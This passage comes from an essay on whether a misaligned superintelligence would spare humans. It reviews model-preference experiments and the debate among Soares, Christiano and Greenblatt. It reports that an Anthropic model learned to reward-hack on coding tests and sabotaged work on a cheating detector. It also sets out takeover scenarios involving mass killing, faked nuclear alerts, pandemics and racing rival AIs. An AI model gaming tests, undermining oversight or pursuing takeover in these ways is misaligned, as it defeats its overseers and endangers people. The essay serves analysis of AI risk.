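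Anthropic found something similar in November 2025 with cheating that arises in ordinary training. Its researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test report success without solving the problem. They then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked it to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

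In one of Anthropic's follow-up experiments, researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. In another, they gave the misbehaving model standard safety training in the form of conversations. It then behaved well in conversations but kept misbehaving when it worked on tasks by itself. The second result is a small, real example of kind behaviour that was only superficial.

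These experiments count against the hope that a misaligned AI would lose its obedience but keep its kindness. If good and bad traits come in bundles, an AI misaligned enough to seize power would probably have lost its kindness too. It might even dislike people, which would be worse than indifference. But in both cases the models learned behaviour that suggested bad character. An AI that took over because it pursued an innocent-looking goal too hard might not have learned to think of itself as bad. Bundling also gives developers some reason to hope that training an AI on a modest range of kind behaviour could make it kind in general.

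### How models rank human lives

Researchers can also ask models directly how much they value people. Mazeika and colleagues did this by showing models two descriptions of the world at a time from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asking which they preferred, "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders. Larger models answered surprisingly consistently, and the largest preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* less than 1 percent of the time.

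To compare lives, they offered different numbers of people from different groups, and fitted each group *X* with the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *N* is the number of people and *U* is how much the model values the outcome. They then worked out how many people in one group the model valued as much as one person in another. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans.

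The last result concerns wellbeing, measured in years of healthy life. The researchers did not ask GPT-4o to choose between its own survival and a human's, so the result may be less worrying for human survival than it looks. A critic who tried a similar question on the smaller GPT-4o-mini found that it valued healthy years much more when they went to "you" than when they went to "you (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)". The model may have taken "you" to mean a person.

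The ten-to-one figure is less reliable than it sounds, partly because of the curve. If two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e*^(*d*/*a*), where *d* is the difference between their *b* values. If *d* is 0.23, the rate is about 1.3 to one when *a* is 1, but ten to one when *a* is 0.1. A model whose choices depend little on how many people it saves will therefore seem to have strong prejudices even if its preference between nationalities is slight.

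The results also depend on how the question is worded. The original question about lives saved didn't make clear that choosing one group meant letting the other die. When the same critic reran the experiment with this made explicit, GPT-4o's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives fell from 6.2 to 1.7. One of the original researchers replied that the team had meant the models to compare two pieces of news, and that letting models reason before answering also brings the rates much closer to 1.

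Some models may have no underlying preference, even if forced choices produce a full ranking. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o ranked nationalities when it had to favour one, but consistently valued lives equally when it could choose a neutral answer. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compared 24 models, 48 to 100 percent of answers about stated preferences were neutral when the researchers allowed neutral answers.

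There is less evidence about the newest models. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it ranks prominent people, companies and countries instead of weighing human lives against an AI's interests. One of its questions about pairs of people is "Who do you care about more?" Such a ranking can't show whether the model would give up anything for either person. An AI that favored humans only when it had to sacrifice nothing could produce the same ranking as one that would give up a galaxy for them.

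Another finding in *Utility Engineering* affects how much concern would be enough. The researchers asked models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after one to sixty months. GPT-4o discounted the future roughly as people do, on a curve that falls quickly at first and then flattens, so that something *t* years away is worth 1/(1 + *kt*) as much as the same thing now. Another month's delay can noticeably reduce the value of something a year away, but it reduces the value of something a billion years away by less than a ten-billionth. A superintelligence that discounted this way could seem impatient and still accept a delay for humans' sake, if most of what it wanted lay in the distant future. However, GPT-4o's answers about money are weak evidence of how patient a superintelligence would be.

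### Do models act on what they prefer?

A preference protects people only if the AI acts on it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between pairs of outcomes. Many of the outcomes were a number of lives saved, either among people of a particular religion or nationality or among animals. The choices were so consistent that rankings fitted to some of them predicted 94 percent of the rest.

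They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would supposedly fund an outcome that the model had ranked high or one that it had ranked low. Other AIs judged the entries without knowing which was which. Here is how often the judges preferred the first entry in each pair, leaving out ties:

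| Comparison | First entry preferred |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% |

The models wrote better essays when someone urged them to, but offering them an outcome they preferred worked no better than offering none. Of these experiments, this one is closest to the choice in the argument for slight kindness, because writing a better essay takes a model almost no effort. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, and both outcomes often involved saving lives. Still, the result fits Greenblatt's worry that an AI might have a small priority and never get round to acting on it.

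The models did write worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose. This suggests that values developers deliberately train into models affect their behavior more than preferences nobody intended. If the pattern holds for more capable AIs, character training would protect humans better than concern that arose by accident.

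*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) found a similar gap in games. The researchers told models to play characters with 24 different sets of priorities, such as caring about the environment or about other players' earnings. They measured the models' preferences with 15 standard tests, then had them play three games in which private gain conflicted with the common good. The preferences measured by the tests did not consistently predict how the models played. Play in one game helped predict play in the others, which suggests that the models had some stable tendencies that the tests did not reliably measure.

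These gaps might close as AIs improve. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. Larger models more often named the option they had ranked highest, and the largest did so more than 60 percent of the time. But the models only had to answer a question, while a superintelligence would have to act on its concern for humans as its factories spread across the planet.

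### When a model holds all the money

Language models are more generous in the dictator game than people, who give away 28 percent of the money on average. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models, all fairly old by now, and found that most of them usually split the money equally. When the models split it unequally, most tended to give away more than half.

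Generosity falls when models stop to think. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had four pairs of models play the game 100 times each. One model in each pair answered at once and the other reasoned first:

| Developer | Share given without reasoning | Share given with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 47.3% | 29.7% |
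| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 41.0% | 32.1% |

OpenAI's o1 gave nothing in 16 percent of its games. Giving dropped more steeply in a game where each of four players could pay into a shared pot that doubled the money. GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time when it answered at once, but only 33 percent when researchers made it reason in fifteen steps.

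This looks like a small example of what some people fear, that reflection would strip an AI of its kindness. But the effect wasn't universal, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet still paid into the pot 93 percent of the time with extended thinking. Where generosity did fall, it stayed far above what slight kindness requires. Even DeepSeek's R1 gave away more than a quarter of the money, a share hundreds of millions of times larger than a billionth.

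The bigger problem is that a model can't spend $10, so giving half of it away doesn't deprive the model of anything it is known to want. It may split the money equally because that is what a polite assistant would say. The models' answers also change for reasons that have little to do with generosity, and humans couldn't rely on a superintelligence whose treatment of them varied in this way. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini gave away far more when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". Several models became more generous when the researchers gave them the general instructions that DeepSeek gives its own chatbot.

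Some games vary how much a player must give up to be generous. *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2025) compared people with GPT-4o in eight three-player games. People's choices were fairly evenly split in most of the games, whereas GPT-4o strongly favoured one option in nearly all of them. In one game, the deciding player could take $1 and leave the other two 75 cents each, or take 50 cents so that the others got $1 each. But helping the two strangers in that game means giving up half of what the player could have had, while a superintelligence would have to give up perhaps a billionth to spare humans.

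Of these experiments, only Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition offers a model anything like that bargain. A proper test would let a model help people by giving up a millionth of something it demonstrably works to get. Even then, today's models might help because they are used to people watching and grading them, and a superintelligence that had taken over would no longer have that reason.

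## Would a slight concern protect humans as they are?

An AI could reliably devote a billionth of its resources to people and still leave them with lives they hated. Soares thinks an AI that cared a little about humans might not ask before helping them or accept a refusal. People who hear that an AI might care a little about humans probably imagine it would do both, as a decent neighbour would.

In his 2023 exchange with Christiano, Soares called this kind of concern *pseudokindness*. Christiano had used "kindness" to mean a willingness to spend something on what existing weaker beings want, and Soares thought the word had too many other connotations. He accepted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought the definition could be interpreted in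 many ways, most of which would turn out badly for humans.

### Four ways to give people what they want

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares list things an AI might do if it devoted a small budget to "free people getting what they want". They offer these as examples rather than predictions, and expect reality to be stranger.

The AI might grant any wish within some limit on energy and matter. Humanity would then last until someone wished for its destruction, and if only one person in a billion wanted that, there would be about eight such people. The AI could keep people apart so that they couldn't kill one another, but all except the most cautious might still ruin their own lives or minds. Soares mentions teenagers who might permanently commit themselves to foolish philosophies if they had the power to. He also asks what the AI would do with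 a baby, who wants milk and company but has never asked to grow up. The AI would have to decide whether to let it age.

Another AI might keep humans but edit them to suit its tastes, or gradually steer their development toward what it preferred. People have done this to dogs. Most pug owners love their dogs, but breeders who liked flat faces have left many pugs struggling to breathe.

Or the AI might govern people for tens of thousands of years by the values of the 2020s, when its training began. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a future "outright dystopian" in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the supplement. An AI that had governed by the values of 1700 in the same way would have kept slavery legal.

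An AI might copy everyone's brain into a computer, because that would take far fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and then leave the copies to themselves. The first copies to master their simulated world could rule it as dictators until the stars died out.

These futures aren't equally bad. Most people alive now would much rather live under the values of the 2020s than die, even if their distant descendants suffered for it. The list also can't show how likely each outcome is. There are far more ways to misspell a word than to spell it correctly, but most printed words are correct because writers have learned the spelling. Language models have likewise learned a lot about what people mean by help. Soares agrees that a superintelligence could work out what people would consider good treatment, but he doubts that this is what it would care about.

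### Why a small budget doesn't settle it

A limit on how much the AI will give up for people doesn't limit what it does to them. Once it has accepted the delay needed to keep eight billion people alive, keeping eight billion slightly different people instead would delay it about as much. Even a very weak preference could then decide whether it changes people or leaves them as they are.

Let *w* again be the weight the AI puts on its concern for humans. Suppose that editing people would lose a share *s* of the value this concern gives it, and that some other drive, with weight *e*, favours the edited people. The AI edits them if

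*e* > *w* × *s*

If *w* is a billionth and editing loses only a thousandth of the concern's value, the other drive needs a weight of just over a trillionth to outweigh that loss. Christiano argues that tiny preferences matter when an AI has little to lose by acting on them. This also applies to its tiny preferences about what the people it keeps should be like.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's drives to interfere with one another like this. Nature lovers might make an exception for screwworm flies, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would similarly probably want to change some things about them.

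Something close to humans might satisfy the AI's concern better than humans do. Habryka expects that an AI with some concern for humanlike things would base that concern on an exaggerated ideal of a human. He speculates that a language model's ideal might be a mind much better suited than any real person to producing internet text. By the same reasoning, a model trained to please its users might prefer users who are always delighted. Soares takes this further in a parable, in which an AI fills galaxies with unfeeling "vaguely human-shaped mockeries" that satisfy drives it picked up in training.

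One commenter replied that humans optimised in this way would probably still be people in the ways that matter. That might comfort someone who cares mainly about what fills the galaxies, but it wouldn't help the people the AI replaced.

How easily other drives could distort the concern depends largely on whether the AI counts people's objections. Nearly everyone would object to being replaced or altered against their will. If the AI's concern took those objections into account, *s* would be close to 1, and another drive would have to be about as strong as the concern itself to distort it.

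### Would the AI stop when people objected?

Christiano thinks ordinary helpers take into account the objections of the people they help. Soares's picture suggests that helping someone without doing anything as bad as murder requires a rare and precise kind of caring. Christiano called this "really misleading" about how values work.

Soares answered that he wasn't imagining people who hated the help. People's preferences aren't entirely consistent, so they might agree to every step and still end up somewhere they would never have chosen. An AI might offer a woman a better memory, then less need for sleep, then freedom from grief. If each change removed 1 percent of what remained of the traits she had originally wanted to keep, less than 1 percent would be left after 500 changes, even though she had agreed to every one.

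Soares thinks the AI could avoid this only by working out in advance where people would want to end up. Yudkowsky calls this target coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and were more like the people they wish they were. Soares expects an AI with some concern for preferences to be more likely to follow what people say they want, or what their behaviour suggests they want, than to follow their CEV.

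Christiano replied that an AI doesn't need anything so elaborate to avoid outcomes that people would consider as bad as death. In practice, respecting someone involves ideas like autonomy and self-determination, and attention to what they currently want. A surgeon can accept a patient's refusal without a theory of what the patient would want after ten thousand years of thought. Another commenter added that someone who cares about an alien's preferences can also care about how the alien would choose to reflect on them, since that choice is also a preference.

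Christiano's reply works well against disasters that people can foresee and refuse, but less well against the woman's 500 small changes, because she never objects to any of them. But people also change a lot without an AI's help, and few adults have become what they wanted to be at six. A slow drift that people agree to at each step might be a loss, but it is strange to put it in the same category as being killed.

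Yudkowsky and Soares concede that developers wouldn't have to list every human value and give each the right weight. They say developers could in principle build an AI that aimed at whatever humans are trying to do, and that humanity might one day learn how. They doubt that today's methods could produce such an AI, because developers train AIs without understanding what goes on inside them. But the concession still helps Christiano, who hopes that a cruder version will arise by accident. That version would only have to be good enough to stop when people said no.

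### Leaving people alone

An AI that was unsure how to help could do nothing. One commenter pointed out that a human who feared ruining aliens' lives by granting their wishes could leave them alone. Another suggested that the simplest version of pseudokindness is strict nonintervention, in which the AI gives people a fixed allowance of computing power and lets their world run undisturbed.

Leaving people alone would be easy if they lived on a distant planet that the AI had no plans for, but the AI's industry would probably start on Earth. It would then have to protect people from its waste heat and let sunlight reach them, which Christiano guessed would delay an AI by about a month.

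The AI would also have to decide how much disturbance was acceptable. If it limited waste heat to 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, it would warm the planet by about 0.7 °C. A limit ten times stricter would keep the warming below a tenth of a degree, but would also leave the AI with a tenth as much industry when it moved into space. Catching up would take 3.3 more doublings, or about six and a half weeks if industry doubled every two weeks, and that delay would lose the AI 23 trillionths of the reachable universe. An AI willing to give up a billionth could easily accept the stricter limit, though if it were willing to give up only a trillionth, it couldn't accept either limit.

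Even complete protection from the AI's industry might not be enough. The commenter who proposed strict nonintervention admitted that a world can destroy itself without outside interference, as humanity may be about to do with AI.

An AI could therefore avoid harming people through clumsy help by leaving them alone, but its other projects could still harm them as a side effect. It might object only to deliberate harm, much as some people who would never poison a river still buy goods from factories that do. To protect people, it would have to care about the harm its factories did as well as the harm it did on purpose.

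### How far Soares moved

At the start of the exchange, Soares guessed that people would mostly be dead rather than warped by an AI into something unrecognisable. By the end he had moved "somewhat" toward the view that an AI with more or less random goals would keep existing humans and warp them in a direction it preferred. He was persuaded by the argument that AIs might commonly end up with preferences about existing beings. He thought this plausibly supported the new view to a threshold of at least one in a thousand, and said he wasn't sure where he would end up.

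He also began to consider an AI that confined people to a small territory and then gave them more power than they could use wisely. Another participant said they already held a similar view.

One commenter offered a good reason to expect humans to survive even if the AI misunderstood much about them, such as their art, marriages and religions. The wish not to die is so simple and deep-seated that almost any measure of what humans want would include it.

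### Could survival be worse than death?

An AI that picks up a trace of human kindness might also pick up a trace of human cruelty. One commenter asked Christiano why an AI that spent a trillionth of its resources on protecting weaker beings couldn't spend another trillionth on watching its enemies suffer or exercising arbitrary power over others. The commenter said they might, from a purely selfish point of view, prefer the AI to kill everyone, but were very confused about how to think about such choices.

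Tormenting people would take about as few resources as looking after them, so if a faint kindness is enough to save humans, a faint cruelty is enough to harm them. The outcome would then depend on which was stronger, or on how the AI divided people between the two. A commenter worried about human rulers similarly predicted that once the powerful no longer needed anyone else's work, some of the powerless would live in pleasant charity zones and many others in zones run by someone less nice.

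Christiano replied that he had been arguing only against the idea that an AI wouldn't care about humans either way. He found it entirely plausible that an AI would care in a way that conflicted with what people wanted. But he thought training was much less likely to produce spite than human evolution was. In a small tribe, a reputation for revenge can keep attackers away. He couldn't see what an AI would gain from spite during training. He expected an AI that learned to make threats to use them mostly as a tool, without enjoying them.

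The commenter suggested that developers might make AIs spiteful by training them against one another to make them more competitive, or by trying to teach them fairness and justice, since many people's sense of justice includes wanting wrongdoers to suffer. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent extreme suffering, describes plans to develop tests for spite and changes to training that would discourage it. The group also wants to know when AIs should punish. Rewarding an AI for punishing might make it vengeful, but an AI that could never punish couldn't deter anyone.

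GPT-4o gave hostile answers after it was trained to write insecure code, which also weakens Christiano's reply a little. Such answers are far from a lasting wish to hurt people, but they show that an AI can pick up nasty behaviour without gaining anything by it.

Suffering that an AI caused without wanting to would be easier to prevent. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, an essay about what human rulers would do with unlimited power, argues that suffering probably exists because it was useful in evolution, and that machines built from scratch for some other purpose wouldn't need it. Even if suffering were the most efficient way to do something, a minuscule concern about it would be enough to make a ruler choose another method. But the essay accepts that some rulers might deliberately torture their enemies forever. A minuscule concern wouldn't stop a ruler whose wish to do that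 was stronger.

The commenter's larger worry was that people who heard about slight kindness would picture survivors living long, happy lives and become too relaxed about misaligned AI. Christiano answered that his objection to the claim that AIs wouldn't care was that it was wrong, not that it was too alarming. He doubted that misaligned AI accounted for most of the risk of futures full of suffering, and wasn't sure that it raised that risk at all. Even if he is right, the commenter has a point about what people would picture, because an AI that would use resources to keep people alive might still treat them badly.

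### Respecting people or preferring a kind of person

A kind concern could still kill everyone. Someone who wants the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible may wish people well, but human bodies produce pleasure inefficiently. With enough power, such a person would have a reason to turn them into something better at feeling good. In the essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that, at least in theory, utilitarians therefore have the same problem as an AI that makes paperclips. Someone who cares only about a favourite pattern will want to replace existing creatures, because they are unlikely to match it.

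Carlsmith uses "niceness" differently, to mean giving direct weight to what the beings in front of you want. He discusses a conversation in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens. Fridman would want the aliens' world to be different, but he wouldn't slaughter them all to escape. The aliens don't want to die, and that is a reason not to kill them, even if he could fill their planet with something he liked more.

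Carlsmith connects this with liberal tolerance. He imagines law-abiding people who love paperclips and fill their garages with them. Their neighbours may think this is a terrible waste of money, but it is none of their business. He calls the urge to interfere a *meddling preference*. An AI that edited humans or froze their values would have meddling preferences, even if it was fond of them. An AI that respected boundaries could let people run their own lives even if it didn't know what was best for them, which is close to what Christiano has in mind.

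Carlsmith's account of niceness also rules out an AI that simply gives everyone what they want. Such an AI would serve sadists, and its rule would give little guidance about people who might or might not come to exist. But respecting boundaries still requires someone to decide where one person's territory ends. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have a right to theirs, and an AI might ask whether humans have a right to their sunlight. He also doesn't claim that many different minds would naturally arrive at respect for boundaries. His distinction makes it clearer that developers should check whether an AI that speaks warmly of humanity wants to protect the people who exist or just likes the idea of humans.

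### Care for all sentient life

Some people want AI to care about much more than humans. *The real AI nightmare*, a 2024 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, proposed "sentient alignment", in which AI would act in the interest of every being that can feel pleasure or pain, including animals and perhaps AIs. The article was partly a response to meat and fish producers that are testing AI systems, some of which use electric shocks, to manage their animals.

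Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and later started Safe Superintelligence, made a similar proposal in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025). He thinks companies should build an AI that is "robustly aligned to care about sentient life specifically". This might be easier than making it care only about humans, he argued, because the AI would itself be sentient. He thinks people feel some empathy for animals because the brain understands others with the same circuits it uses to understand itself, and that an AI might do the same.

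Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might not be sentient, and that even a sentient one probably wouldn't want a universe full of flourishing sentient minds. Humans are sentient and still run factory farms, so sentience doesn't guarantee much concern for other sentient beings.

Patel raised a different problem, which is that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, perhaps quadrillions, and humans will be a very small fraction of the total. If the aim is for humans to keep some control over the future, he said, caring about sentient life may be the wrong goal. Sutskever agreed that it might not be the best criterion. He also said that people might not like the results if an extremely powerful AI cared for sentient life single-mindedly, and that it would help if someone could cap the power of the strongest AIs.

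Equal treatment might still be enough for humans at first. Among a quadrillion minds, eight billion people would be entitled to about 8 millionths of all resources, thousands of times more than the billionth that would probably preserve the Earth. But their share would shrink if the AI kept making more minds. If it used all the Sun's energy to run minds on 100 watts each, an equal share would match what a human body uses but leave nothing for growing food. If the digital minds needed only one watt each, an equal share would be one watt, which is too little to keep a human body alive.

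People's fate would then depend on Carlsmith's distinction. An AI that cared about the minds that already existed would stop making new ones before the old ones starved, while one that wanted as much sentient life as possible would see each human body as space for a hundred other minds.

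## When would sparing humans stop being cheap?

A month's delay is a tiny loss to an AI that has already won and has no rivals. Before it has won, a month's delay might decide whether it wins. An AI whose concern for humans is real but makes up only a billionth of what it cares about could therefore kill most of them while taking power and then look after the survivors.

In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano says he thinks humanity is most likely to die after a takeover because powerful AIs are fighting one another. He also lists weak AIs that kill people to take over, and AIs whose goals are incompatible with human survival, perhaps because they dislike humans or want to turn the Earth into a giant data centre. He considers all three more likely than the case the post describes, in which an AI doesn't care about people at all and kills them while gathering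 resources.

### Killing to win

Suppose an AI could take over with a plan that kills many people or with a gentler one, and that people would survive if the gentler plan failed. Let Δ be the amount by which killing raises the AI's chance of success. If controlling the universe is worth 1 to the AI and human survival is worth *w*, it chooses the gentler plan only if

*w* > Δ

If killing people raises the AI's chance of success by one percentage point, the AI will spare them only if *w* is more than a hundredth. That is over 600 million times the concern needed to accept a month's delay. A *w* of a billionth would be enough only if the AI was already so powerful that killing people improved its chances by less than one in a billion.

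In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt agrees that very small motives probably wouldn't prevent many deaths during a takeover. He thinks a large one could, such as when keeping humans alive is one of the AI's main aims. But even if the AI gave human survival a thousandth of its total concern, which he would call large, that would protect people only when killing them raised the takeover's chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

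People disagree about how much killing humans would help an AI. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes argued that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that once it had enough robots to keep industry running, an engineered virus would remove most of these threats at once. Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, and that plotters often do best by keeping them that way. Commenters objected that coup leaders want a population to rule over. Greenblatt pointed out that rulers who live off minerals need very few citizens. Someone answered that even those rulers have to sell the minerals, and that mass murder brings sanctions. An AI with its own factories would not depend on customers in this way.

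Greenblatt has a better argument about timing. An AI that kills people early provokes a strong response while it is still weak, and it can avoid this by quietly gaining power first. He cites *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of an AI takeover, in which killing people at the end barely changes the AIs' chances of taking over and killing them earlier wouldn't have helped. Sparing people might also keep some of them as allies for a while. The most dangerous period is therefore when an AI no longer needs human workers but still has reason to fear them.

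A very sudden takeover might skip that period. The commenter who mentioned the virus found it plausible that humans would survive a takeover only if a single AI leapt so far ahead that it could spare them without effort. The commenter also noted that Greenblatt considers such leaps unlikely.

The AI might also stop killing once further killing would gain it little. Suppose killing 30 percent of people raises its chance of success by five percentage points, and killing another 60 percent adds only a tenth of a point. An AI that valued human survival a hundredth as much as success, with that value spread equally over everyone, would kill the 30 percent and spare the rest, while one that valued it a billionth as much would kill all 90 percent. A moderately strong concern for humans could therefore save billions of people and still not prevent mass killing.

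Another commenter thought an AI's easiest route to power might be to fake messages that would start a nuclear war, provided enough robots and factories survived to rebuild. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and he saw no strong argument that the cold and famine afterwards would kill far more than the bombs. The commenter accepted that their higher estimate was probably out of date. Christiano added that weak AIs might threaten people to make them back down, and then carry out the threats.

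Failed takeover attempts could also kill people, and a kind AI that later took over could not save them. If 20 rogue AIs each had an independent 5 percent chance of being in a position where a pandemic would help them, the chance that at least one would benefit from a pandemic is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. For kindness to prevent such a pandemic, all 20 would have to care strongly about people, including the 19 that never end up in charge. Greenblatt points out that efforts to stop these attempts could save many lives even if some AI eventually took over.

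### Killing to stay in power

Soares argues that even after winning, an AI might kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. According to *The Problem*, a superintelligence that could easily get rid of all its rivals for good would probably do so.

Shulman thinks the superintelligence could instead give everyone superintelligent guards, using far less than a trillionth of its resources. It wouldn't have to invent anything new, because it would already use equally secure machines everywhere else. The guards could also run the humans' living quarters and control any technology there.

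Guards would take a larger share of the AI's resources at first. If they used 100 watts per person, about as much as a human body, guarding everyone would take roughly 5 percent of the energy humanity uses today. While the AI's industry used only about as much energy as humanity does now, this would slow its growth, leaving it a little less than a tenth of a doubling behind. If its industry doubled every month, the delay would be about two days, which would lose it roughly a trillionth of the reachable universe. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for humans would easily accept that loss, but one willing to give up only a trillionth might not.

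The guards might also fail, though Christiano thinks the AI could push the chance of serious trouble well below one in a billion. If the AI had a one in a billion chance of losing everything, it would need a concern of more than a billionth to accept that risk, however little energy the guards used. If humans could destroy at most a thousandth of what it had, a concern of just over a trillionth would be enough.

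One commenter on Soares's post suspected that the AI would worry more about its own successors than about rivals built by humans, since a superintelligence is far better than humans at building new superintelligences. Another replied that it could worry about both. That's true, but an AI that had made itself safe from its own successors would probably have little to fear from anything humans could build. A third commenter suggested that the AI could destroy human technology, which would keep humans from building a rival any time soon. But most people need modern supply chains to stay alive, so the AI would have to feed them afterwards.

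### Racing a rival

Suppose two AIs own equally large industries that double every month, and they will eventually divide the reachable universe in proportion to their industries' size. One stops growing for a month to get people to safety. The other doubles in that month, so the AI that stopped ends up with a third of the universe instead of half.

If sparing humans makes an AI lose a sixth of everything it and its rival could reach, it would have to value human survival at more than a sixth of the universe to accept the loss. That is about 11 billion times as much as an AI with no rival would need to value it.

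The loss depends on how fast industry grows. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy could double about once a year, while Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling every week:

| Time for industry to double | Final share after waiting a month | Share of the universe lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 48.6% | 1.4% |
| 1 month | 33.3% | 16.7% |
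| 1 week | 4.7% | 45.3% |

Fast growth makes it easier for an AI without rivals to protect people, because it can quickly make up the lost growth afterwards. In a race, it can't catch up with a rival that is growing just as fast. Suppose one AI limited its waste heat to 1 percent of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, while another let its own reach 100 percent. The first would have a hundredth as much industry as the second and would get about 1 percent of the universe, however fast the two grew. Its restraint wouldn't save the Earth either, because the other AI's heat would still make the planet uninhabitable.

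An AI that couldn't restrain its rival could still build shelters for people. Greenblatt suggests that it could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build them quickly, and pause only while it got people inside. But if it never paused and the shelters took just 1 percent of its industry, it would still end up with 49.75 percent of the universe instead of 50. That loss is 1/400 of the universe, and a concern of a billionth would be 2.5 million times too weak to justify it.

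These figures depend on the AIs dividing the universe peacefully in the end. In a war, the side that was slightly ahead might take everything. Christiano argues that going a few days faster hardly increases what the AIs get in total but can greatly increase what one of them gets.

If the two AIs agreed to wait a month, sparing humans would again mean giving up very little. Their industries would stay equal, and each would still get half the universe, minus the 15 trillionths of that half that cosmic expansion would put out of reach. Only one of them would need to care about humans. It could make up the indifferent one's loss from its own share, and would then give up about 15 trillionths of the universe in total, the same as if it had been alone.

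The AIs would need to be able to check on each other, though. If one secretly kept growing for a single day of that month, it would gain more than half a percent of the universe. In Forethought's interview *how fast is post agi growth*, Binder explains why competition makes it hard to keep growth low. Greenblatt similarly expects that if even a few AIs wanted to expand quickly, they would, unless the others made a deal with them or fought them.

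Commenters on *But why would the AI kill us?* disagreed about how easily AIs would make such deals. One thought coordination was hard for anyone and saw no clear reason why AIs would coordinate more easily with each other than with humans. Another pointed out that the colonial powers fought one another constantly while they conquered other peoples. This commenter expected rival AIs to reach a settlement eventually, but to disempower humans along the way. A third thought AIs could divide the universe and forget to include humanity.

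A settlement would therefore help people only if at least one of the AIs cared about them and the settlement came soon enough. *The Problem* suggests that fast-growing industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, so if the AIs raced for a year before settling, everyone might already be dead.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. If he is right, competition matters much less, and people's survival depends mostly on that AI's goals.

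### Wanting humans dead or different

If an AI wants people gone, its concern for them has to be stronger than that wish. Let *h* be the weight it gives to a world without humans. It spares them only if

*w* > *h* + *c*

where *c* is the share of its resources it would lose by doing so. A concern of a billionth is enough if *h* is a trillionth, but not if *h* is two billionths. No fixed amount of kindness is safe, and even a concern of a thousandth would lose to a wish of a hundredth.

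An AI that only wanted the Earth for something else, such as a data centre, could move people elsewhere first, but that wouldn't satisfy an AI that wanted people dead or different.

Greenblatt thinks an AI could come to care about the condition of the particular humans now alive, because humans feature so heavily in its training. It might, for example, rewire everyone's brain so that they strongly approved of it, which he counts as death if done without their informed consent. He considers this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific.

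This is reasonable, but it also counts against a special fondness for those same humans. It counts less against a general respect for whatever beings already exist, since that doesn't single out humans.

### Never getting round to it

If a company takes in $100 billion a year, a billionth of its income is $100, and a meeting to decide how to spend that would cost more in staff time. Greenblatt thinks this kind of overhead is why organisations neglect their smallest priorities, and that the problem is worst when the task is unlike anything else the organisation is doing.

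He thinks AIs in the middle of a massive industrial expansion might do better. They would already be deciding where to put factories and how to get rid of heat, so they could protect people by adding a condition to those plans. The extra resources needed would also be small compared with the resources available for it, since a billionth of the reachable universe is about 20 galaxies.

However, the AI would have to act long before it owned any galaxies. When it first took over, a billionth of the world's yearly income would be about $100,000, too little to shelter a village. To spare humanity, it would have to spend far more than a billionth of what it had at the time, based on what it expected to own later. An AI that set its budget one year at a time could let people die even though it cared about them.

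Humans might also have to compete with a huge number of other small priorities, as a commenter on the Redwood Research notes pointed out. If the AI divided its resources equally among a billion priorities, each would get 20 galaxies, far more than the quarter of a galaxy it would lose from a month's delay. With a trillion priorities, each would get only a fiftieth of a galaxy, so the share for the one that favoured humans wouldn't be enough by itself to make up for the delay.

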